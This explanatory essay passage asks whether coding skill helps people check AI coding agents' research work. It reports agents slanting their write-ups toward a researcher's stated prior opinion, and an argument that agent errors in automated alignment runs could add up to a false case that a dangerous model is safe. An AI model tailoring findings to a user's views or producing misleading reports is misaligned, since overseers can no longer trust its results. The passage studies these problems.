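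Programming skill would not always help researchers detect bias in an agent's work. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a study in which two agents each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the prompt included a researcher's prior opinion, the agents analyzed the data differently, but their overall estimates did not shift. The bias appeared in how they wrote up the results. A sociologist who knew the subject might spot a slanted write-up more easily than an engineer checking the code.

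Both positions can therefore be right about different people. Agents help most when the user knows the subject and can tell whether a result makes sense. Monperrus, who gives advice to doctoral students online, expects speed at writing routine analysis code to become less valuable, and experimental design and the discipline to make an agent's work checkable to become more so. This is an opinion, but it fits Galiani's results. A timed coding test like the one that barely predicted mentors' ratings at MATS would be a poor way to find people with that discipline.

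It is less clear how much better engineers are at checking agents' work. Hiring managers have said that senior engineers get better code out of agents than junior engineers do, but a real test would give programmers and non-programmers the same faulty experiments and count the faults each group found. Even specialists struggle to check long runs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

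*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that mistakes like these could add up to a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Engineers could catch some of these mistakes by reading the code, but they would be less likely to catch an error that the agents make consistently and that people tend to make too.
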